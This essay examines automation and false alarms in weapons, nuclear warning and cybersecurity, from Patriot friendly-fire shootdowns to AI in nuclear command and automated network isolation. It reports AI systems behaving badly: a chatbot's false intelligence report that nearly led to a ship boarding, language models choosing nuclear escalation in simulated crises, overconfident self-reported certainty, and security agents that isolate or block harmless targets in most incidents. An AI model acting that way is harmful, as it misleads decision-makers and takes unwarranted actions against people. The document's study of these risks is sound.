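The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board believed that a wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder.

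Waiting would probably have helped as well, because the computer was likely to reclassify the track once the Tornado's path changed. But a long wait could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had taught this crew little about spotting false alarms.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes. The British summary does not name the engagement mode, but it was probably semi-automatic, since the crew decided to fire and then launched. CSET reports that mode for some of the 2003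 incidents. A human in the loop approved the shot based on a wrong label and the lack of a reply from a failed transponder.

### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

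On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's explanation. One battery reported White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre labelled the track as one. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also identified a missile and concluded that it was heading towards them. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

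Hawley adds a fact that the official summary left out, which is that the missile on the screens was a false track created by radar interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. According to the MIT slides, crews' simulators did not train them for false targets.

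If the radars produced the ghost between them, this was a common-cause failure, and the agreement that reassured the crews was worth very little.

Hawley also says that the officer directing the batteries only wanted the launchers prepared when he said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. One fired, and its missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

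This explains how an order to prepare could appear in the official summary as an order to launch. Hawley was well placed to know, since he led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews performed. The officer's intent is harder to establish. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, which Patriot crews can do. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details.

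The standby rule was a reasonable attempt to restore human control over firing. But it relied on a switch that prepared a battery to fire in one mode and made it fire in another, so the officer giving the order could not safely use it without knowing which mode each battery was in.

### Millions of chances to be wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The panel put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though its own figures give nearly 4,600 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

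If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. The chance of at least one wrongful shot then depends on the error rate like this:

| Wrongful shots per observation | Expected number in the war | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2.4% |

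Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2.46 million observations, or about one error per 1.2 million. But two of the 11 targets it engaged (18%) were friendly. *Machine Failing* puts the share at 25% because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired on Patriot.

The calculation is rough because many flights never came near most of the batteries, and a battery in range would observe the same aircraft repeatedly. Errors were also much more likely in some situations, such as when an aircraft whose transponder had failed descended towards a battery.

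A missing IFF reply was weak evidence because of the same ratio. If one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to answer, 4,600 friendly flights for each enemy missile would produce 46 silent friendly aircraft per missile. The flight-path criteria would have had to be very specific to missiles to overcome those odds, and the ones the Tornado met were too broad. The true failure rate is not public, but the panel wrote that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough support to fix Mode 4.

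### What changed, and at what cost

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again during the war and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

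The Air Force gave up a lot of protection by withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. In 1991, a single Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, about nine times as many people as Patriot killed by mistake in 2003. Withdrawing the authority made sense only if few more missiles were coming, or if no quicker remedy for the false alarms was available.

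Other changes reduced false alarms without making it harder to fire at a real missile. The RAF decided to retest each aircraft's IFF after take-off and to extend the cockpit warning to every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and connecting Patriot better to other air-defence systems. In signal detection theory, these measures improve the sensor, while the Air Force's restriction only raised the threshold for firing.

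It is less clear how much the crews can contribute. The panel wanted operators to have more control, and the Army added more oversight of launch decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But Hawley found that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests. The Army's air-defence chief had described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all.

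*Machine Failing* also argues that more experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had little time or information for overruling the system. It blames a development process that consulted operators too late to change the design. The argument about experience fits the Tornado case well, since the crew's only two clues both pointed to a missile. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because an officer who knew his batteries were in automatic mode could have kept their launchers on standby.

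Neither Hawley nor the panel wants to abolish the automatic mode, because both accept that a crew could not keep up with a heavy missile attack without it. But in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying, so the Army was wrong to make automatic mode the default.

### Friendly fire since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after the jet's crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking the carrier group. Investigators found that the ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).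 The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

Gettysburg uses Aegis, a combat system with an automatic firing mode much like Patriot's. CSET writes that the Navy's training favours human judgement over automation, unlike the Army's approach before 2003. The published findings describe no automatic launch and hold the ship's captain responsible for deciding to fire. The Navy later relieved him of command.

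Automation did affect what he and his crew believed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF equipment had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. So automation bias could contribute to a shootdown even when a person decides to fire.

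U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. It did not mention the IFF equipment. But officers told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

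In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during fighting with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports, including AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cited unnamed sources who believed a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. If the sources were right, a pilot probably made the mistake rather than an automated battery. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible when Air Data News published *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*.

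## AI in military warning and nuclear decisions

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst who produced the report had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

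In this incident, a false detection passed through several people and nearly led one nuclear-armed state to use force against another's ship. No nuclear weapon was involved and no machine had authority to act, but the incident is a useful guide to what AI might do inside a nuclear warning system.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave the chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.

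The analyst's exact question is not public, and it is unclear how much of the searching the chatbot did. In Ynet's account, the system drew on signals intelligence stored in government databases, whereas Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, describes the analyst using the chatbot to combine the two kinds of material. The analyst could have gone back to documents they had picked themselves, but might not have known what to check if the software picked them. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

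The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. Officers who read such reports every day began planning an interception.

The account comes from anonymous sources, and not all of them vouch for every part of it. CNN's own wording, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, gives these numbers:

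| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Just before the operation was to begin, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. Nobody has publicly explained why they took a closer look. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

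CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" depends on one person's word, although the decision to call off the boarding supports it. Three Democratic senators who asked for an investigation wrote more cautiously of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact.

### The same mistake without AI

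In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. American officials had been very sure of their intelligence, which they had produced without a chatbot's help. The affair caused lasting anger in China but no fighting, so "almost started a war" may be too strong for the 2026 episode as well. However, a boarding by armed troops in wartime would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

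In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on.

The Chinese ship illustrates two ways that can happen. If one chatbot interpreted both the open sources and the signals intelligence, a single misreading could have produced a finding that two kinds of evidence seemed to support. In June 1980, one faulty chip similarly put false missiles on three sets of screens. The reformatting may also have removed signs of error. Officers in 1980 distrusted their displays partly because the numbers looked wrong, but a language model asked for a standard report will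 normally produce one without such oddities, whether or not the facts are right.

How much the finding should have been trusted also depends on why the analyst was looking at this ship. In a hypothetical example, the chatbot flags 95% of ships that carry nuclear parts and 1% of those that do not. If only one ship in 10,000 carries such parts, about one flag in 106 is correct. If earlier intelligence had already put the chance for this ship at one in ten, the flag raises it to about 91%. A reader therefore needs to know whether a report began with a tip or with a search through many manifests.

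There was also time to check the underlying intelligence. A cargo ship covers perhaps 25 kilometres in an hour, so the delay would have hardly affected the operation. SAC's crews in 1980 had a better reason to act before checking, because a real attack could have destroyed their bombers within minutes.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons is usually about the launch. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that he was as keen as anyone to bring AI into the armed forces but hesitated to use it in nuclear command and control. American commanders have since distinguished between using AI to inform decisions and letting it make them. Most practical questions are about using AI to inform decisions, and the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence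 and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of particular uses. Three uses matter most for false alarms.

**Sorting sensor data.** A warning satellite picks up many hot or bright objects, and software has to separate rocket motors from fires and reflections. Programmers can write the rules themselves or train a model to learn rules from recorded examples. Either way, the output is a detection, so the same trade-off between misses and false alarms applies.

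Warning officers compare satellite data with radar data, and both with what they know about the political situation. A model could do this continuously and give one estimate of the chance of an attack. It could also use material that no officer has time to read, such as intercepted messages or reports of troop movements.

**Advising on options.** Once leaders believe an attack may be under way, they have to choose among plans. A language model could summarise the plans, predict how an opponent would respond, or recommend one. Nobody could check its recommendation against a sensor reading, or find out afterwards how the other plans would have turned out.

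### The case that AI would help

The strongest argument for AI is that a model trained on years of sensor recordings might distinguish missiles from harmless events better than hand-written rules do. Sunlight on high clouds caused a false alarm from the Soviet satellite in 1983, and a falling rocket body caused one from an American radar in 1979. In the first section's example, a detector that missed 1% of real events gave about 1,000 false alarms per million checks. If better software moved the readings for real events and non-events one more unit of spread apart, the detector could still miss only 1% and give about 22 false alarms, which changing the threshold alone can't achieve.

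Software can also check for errors that people are slow to notice. In June 1980, false missile counts kept appearing for minutes although the satellites and radars showed nothing. A simple program comparing the displays with the raw data could have flagged the mismatch within a second, and NORAD's repairs that year included some checks of this type.

The other attraction of AI is that it could save time. An American president might have less than ten minutes to decide, so assembling the evidence faster would leave more time for the decision. Tired officers also forget things, and a machine that lists the evidence for and against an attack might keep them from fixating on one alarming number.

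Software can save only so much time, because it cannot analyse evidence that does not exist yet. Even a perfect analyst in Petrov's position would have had to wait for radar data. Faster analysis may also lead governments to expect faster decisions, in which case the president gets no extra time.

### Opaque errors and false confidence

A trained model is least reliable on cases unlike those it learned from, such as a nuclear attack. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), stress that there is little real data to train on. Developers would have to simulate the attacks, and the model would learn what its designers imagine an attack looks like. False alarms are also hard to simulate. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite in September 1983 was rare, and a model trained on data from Oko's first year of full service might have had no example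 of it.

Engineers can trace a failure in hand-written rules to a specific rule and rewrite the program, as Oko's engineers did. A neural network may contain billions of learned numbers, with no single line to correct. Its developers can retrain it on the case it got wrong, but they will find it hard to tell which other cases it would still get wrong.

Combining warning sources in one program can add false alarms and hide their cause. In the first section's example, two independent alarms meant a 49.5% chance that the event was real, because real events and double false alarms each occurred about once in a million checks. Suppose that officers see only the output of a program that combines the two alarms, and that a fault makes the program report an attack once in 100,000 checks, whatever the sensors show. False reports become 11 times as frequent, and the chance that a report is real falls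 to about 8%. The program has become a common cause of error, and because the officers no longer see the separate sensor readings, they cannot notice the disagreement that would have exposed the fault.

The obvious remedy is to let officers see the raw data as well, as SAC did in 1980. This works only if they look at the data and feel able to trust it over the program. Automation bias and a good track record for the program both make that less likely.

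A chatbot adds a further problem because it can give plausible reasons for believing a false alarm. Petrov was suspicious of his system's top reliability rating. If the system had included a language model that he could question, it might have given sensible-sounding explanations for the rating and for why an attack would begin with only five missiles. Such explanations may not describe the calculation that produced the alarm, but an anxious officer could easily mistake a fluent answer for a second opinion.

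Recent wars offer some evidence of how people behave around these systems, though none of it is about nuclear weapons. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Keating, the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system, but it is still unclear how much Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled command system, contributed. The military struck 1,000 targets that day. Even if Maven made no error, it helped people act on old information so quickly that they had less chance to notice it was out of date. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed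 it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

The case for AI looks good where engineers can measure its errors and officers still see the sensor data for themselves. It is weakest for advice about whether to escalate, where neither condition can be met. The case for fusion falls between these and could be strong or weak, depending mostly on whether fusion adds a check or replaces several.

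### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models would behave as national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted more than 300 turns in total.

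On each turn, a model assessed its position and its opponent, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Models threatened strategic nuclear attacks, which target an opponent's homeland, in 76% of the games, but such attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Nuclear threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

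Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2's behavior. In games with no fixed end, it was restrained and never won, so testing it only in those games would have made it look cautious. In games with a known final turn, it won 75% of the time, largely by escalating sharply as the end approached.

That result is an imperfect guide to a real decision that has to be made in ten minutes, because a known last turn changes the incentives in a game. A player who attacks on the final turn can't be punished on the next one, and whoever is ahead when play stops wins. A president facing a real deadline would still have to face the consequences. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to time pressure, or it may have been playing to win under the game's rules. The second explanation is less worrying as evidence about haste, but it still raises concern about how the model would treat a carelessly specified objective.

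The 95% figure needs similar care. Payne's simulation cast the models as leaders in severe crises, offered them nuclear options and scored the outcome, and nobody could be hurt. A model trained on a great deal of strategic theory and fiction may produce what usually happens in such stories. Twenty-one games among three models, all of which have newer successors, cannot give a rate for AI in general. The games also began after the stage at which false alarms matter. The models were told what had happened and had to decide how to respond, so the results don't show whether a model would have treated the 1983 satellite warning as real.

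*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, is a better test of role-play because it compares language models with people. The researchers gave the same decisions in a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to models simulating teams of such experts. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions and in how aggressive they were. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. Petrov's story suggests that individual character may matter much more in a real command post.

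Even so, role-play is good for finding failures. Payne's games show that a model can be restrained under some conditions and use nuclear weapons under others that look only slightly different, which would be a good reason not to rely on its advice in an untested crisis. The games cannot show what a government would do with that advice. Payne does not expect any government to hand the launch decision to a machine. The likelier danger is that a hurried leader accepts a model's recommendations, and measuring that would require studying people under pressure while a model advises them.

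### What the rules require

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders had not said so together before. The commitment is political, and it neither defines control nor provides a means of verification. Even an inspector allowed into a command centre would not know how much the people there relied on software.

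A month later, Congress passed section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section covers how weapons function, how messages from command authorities are checked, and the principle that "positive human actions" are needed to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

These rules address a machine that launches weapons by itself or forges an order, but they would do little about a mistake like the one over the Chinese ship. A person wrote that report, other people believed it, and people would have carried out the boarding. If a similar report helped to persuade a president that an attack had begun, the president would still decide whether to launch, and crews would still carry out the order. Humans would remain in control in the sense of the Lima statement, and section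 1638 would forbid the episode only if accurate warning counted among the "safeguards" whose integrity it protects.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning system and the analysts. An AI framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 repeated the requirement for all national security agencies.

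The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a step the three senators criticised, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The administration could withdraw the memorandum's broader promise about informing the president without Congress. Section 1638 remains because only Congress can repeal it, but its text puts the human action at the point of execution.

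Even that promise did not specify what the human in the loop had to do. The term covers both an analyst who pastes a manifest into a chatbot and forwards the answer, and a general who reads the result and believes it.

### Making human control specific

In a letter in September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons tried to fill this gap. They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship episode and the Minab strike, and to find out whether the government has kept other serious AI failures secret. The last request seems the most useful, because nobody can estimate how often AI-assisted reports go wrong from two cases that reporters happened to uncover.

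They also wanted professional standards under which "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This is the "never" half of the always/never problem, and an agency could be certain of meeting it only by sending out no AI-assisted reports. A rule about process would be easier to enforce. Such a rule could require analysts to declare where they used AI, attach the passages a finding depends on, and have a colleague read the originals before anyone plans an operation. Schuler reports CNN's finding that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different systems and procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims for an "AI-first" force.

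A broader proposal is the fail-safe review, in which a government asks independent experts to check its nuclear weapons, command links and warning systems for anything that could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It led to the coded locks that the Pentagon finished fitting to Trident submarines in 1997. Congress called for another review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged every nuclear-armed state to hold its own.

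Such reviews are attractive because they need no treaty. Russia or China could examine its own systems without revealing a weakness to the United States, and each country would be safer if the others did the same. In response to the ship episode, Chinese analysts called for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. A modest first step would be to exchange review methods but not findings.

For AI, such a review could ask governments to demonstrate the human control they now give assurances about. Reviewers could feed a false attack into the fusion software while the sensors showed nothing, and time how long the officers took to notice. They could plant an error in an AI-written summary and see whether it reached the officer who briefs the president. They could also switch the AI off and check whether staff could still assess a warning. Each test would measure human control, at least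 under the conditions of the exercise.

Reviewers would have to keep their simulated attacks off the live warning system, which NORAD failed to do in November 1979. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also be more suspicious than usual, so a review based on planted errors could overstate how many errors they would catch on an ordinary shift.

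## AI that isolates computers when it detects an attack

When criminals break into a company's network to encrypt its files and demand a ransom, security staff may have less than half an hour to check the alerts and stop the attack. Some companies therefore let software respond before staff do. The software reads alerts from across the network, assesses whether an attack is under way, and cuts off the computer or user account that the intruder seems to be using.

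### From an alert to a cut-off

Microsoft Defender, a security suite for organisations, has a function called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into a single incident and identifies the computers and accounts the attacker controls. It can then disable an account or isolate a computer from everything except the services needed to investigate and repair it. Automatic isolation entered preview in May 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation applies only to end-user workstations and ends automatically after a set time.

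Microsoft describes one such isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, and at 09:23:20 the program it fetched began to run. Two of Defender's detectors raised alerts within the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and choose a response, and another 26 seconds to carry it out, so the computer was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert. No malicious activity followed. But the user may have opened the file as much as 53 minutes earlier, so the attacker may have had longer than 128 seconds.

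Microsoft reports that in a 2023 attack, the intruders tried to encrypt computers about half an hour after their activity began, but failed because Defender had already contained the account they were using. In a slower ransomware attack described by Microsoft (2026), the intruder set off alerts while exploring the network on the first day, and Defender cut off five accounts on the second. Someone who followed up on the first day's alerts could have stepped in before Defender did.

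Wrongly isolating a computer may stop one employee from working for an hour, but if the machine is a server, it can take a company's main service offline. On a university network, many people may share one address, so blocking it can disconnect all of them. A false alarm can also interrupt the repair of an outage, because an engineer using emergency access looks rather like an intruder.

Microsoft says it keeps the confidence behind these actions at 99% or higher, meaning that at least 99% of detections turn out to be real attacks. This measure, called precision, does not cover missed attacks. Microsoft measures it on data from its own customers, and tests new detectors without letting them act before it releases them. The figure is an average, so a company that is attacked less often than most should expect lower precision. If a company has a tenth as many real attacks and the same amount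 of harmless activity, it would get about 10 real detections for every false one instead of 99, which is a precision of about 91%.

### Three ways to respond to 73 attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human and automatic responses in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation mixed attacks with harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the role and usual working hours of the person involved. It labelled the alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1.

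Canale tried three policies. In the first, a person reviewed every alert. In the second, the system immediately isolated the suspected computer if the model classified the alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent everything else to a person. The third policy raised the confidence threshold for isolation to 0.95.

| Policy | Attacks contained, of 73 | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic cut-offs a day | Wrongful cut-offs a day |
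|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | 0 | – |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | – | – | – | 14 | 1.3 |

Automation was about three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks (17 rather than 32). No policy could have contained all 73, because only 39 raised an alert. Most of the difference arose because the model closed alerts about real attacks as harmless. The counts match those of the cheaper of Canale's two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which closed 81 of the 114 alerts and left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. The larger Gemini 4 left 12 without one.

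Each median time covers only the attacks that that policy contained, so the two are not directly comparable. Automation contained fewer than half of the 39 detected attacks, so its median leaves out most of them.

Speed could still make up for the missed attacks if delay allows enough damage. Suppose that containment at the human pace lets through a fraction x of an attack's damage, that automatic containment lets through none, and that wrongful cut-offs do no harm. Across the 39 detected attacks, the total damage equals that of 7 + 32x full attacks under the human policy and 22 under the automatic one. Automation does better only if x exceeds 15/32, or about 47%. Ransomware that starts encrypting after half an hour might well do that much damage before a person acts, but an intruder who spends a day exploring probably would not.

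A company could also let the model isolate machines but not close alerts. That should keep the quick containments and let people find the attacks that the model would have dismissed. But people would still have to review about 60 alerts a day. Automation reduced the reviews from 76 a day to 6, and about 54 of the 70 reviews it saved were alerts that the model closed.

The study scored only one simulated period of a day and a half, so the rates of 2 and 1.3 wrongful cut-offs a day come from just three and two cut-offs. Canale gave the simulated reviewers a delay based on working hours but describes no mistakes by them, and real people reading 76 alerts a day would make some.

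The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would still wrongly cut off about two people or machines a day, but would correctly cut one off only about once a week. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm.

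### Why the stricter threshold did so little

Over the whole test, the system made 24 cut-offs at the 0.8 threshold, three of them wrongful, and 21 at the 0.95 threshold, two of them wrongful. Raising the threshold did little to separate correct cut-offs from wrongful ones because the model's stated confidence was at least 0.95 for most of both.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it is right 95% of the time when it states 95%. Two errors in 21 decisions is worse than that, but even a perfectly calibrated model would make at least two errors in 21 such decisions about 28% of the time. The Brier score is better evidence because it covers more of the model's answers. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

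The problem is wider than security alerts. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models consistently overestimated the security of their own code, so some insecure code would have passed a check that required a confidence of 0.8. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated confidence may reflect a learned way of talking rather than the model's actual uncertainty, and that people may trust a precise number too much.

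The gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy is easy to reduce. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found average gaps of 0.16 to 0.27 in four models. The researchers then used a separate set of answers to convert each stated confidence level to the model's measured accuracy at that level, and the gaps fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, for example, an operator can read its 95% as 70%.

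This correction helps an operator set the threshold, but it does not make the score better at distinguishing attacks from harmless activity. Canale's fine-tuned models are an extreme case. Every training example contained a confidence of 0.9, so the models gave 0.9 with every answer, and no correction could make those identical scores distinguish attacks from harmless activity. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and checking it against alerts the model has not seen, but does not test this.

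*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use data to choose the confidence threshold above which the model answers alone. It passes everything else to a person. For each possible threshold, the operator measures how many cases the model would handle alone and how many of those it would get wrong, then picks one whose error rate is acceptable after allowing for the limited sample. That allowance matters a great deal for rare actions. Two errors in 21 isolations are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 30%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 isolations in a row without a mistake, which a small company might not collect in years.

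Training can also build a threshold into a model without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, 0.5 for sending a real attack to a person and 0 for sending a false alarm to one. If p is the probability of an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it to a person. The reward for closing is therefore higher whenever p is below 40%, but few security teams would knowingly ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being real.

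After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%. Canale offers the reward as a possible explanation. Increasing the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack fivefold, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%, helped in one run but not in another.

### Acting before checking

Language models can also do the whole job themselves, from searching logs to isolating computers. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, an attacker moved from a phishing email to stolen passwords and then towards the company's data. The model had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate computers, block web domains or reset accounts.

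The models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually acted against something harmless as well:

| Model | Incidents in which it acted, of 40 | Incidents with a wrongful action | Wrongful share of the incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

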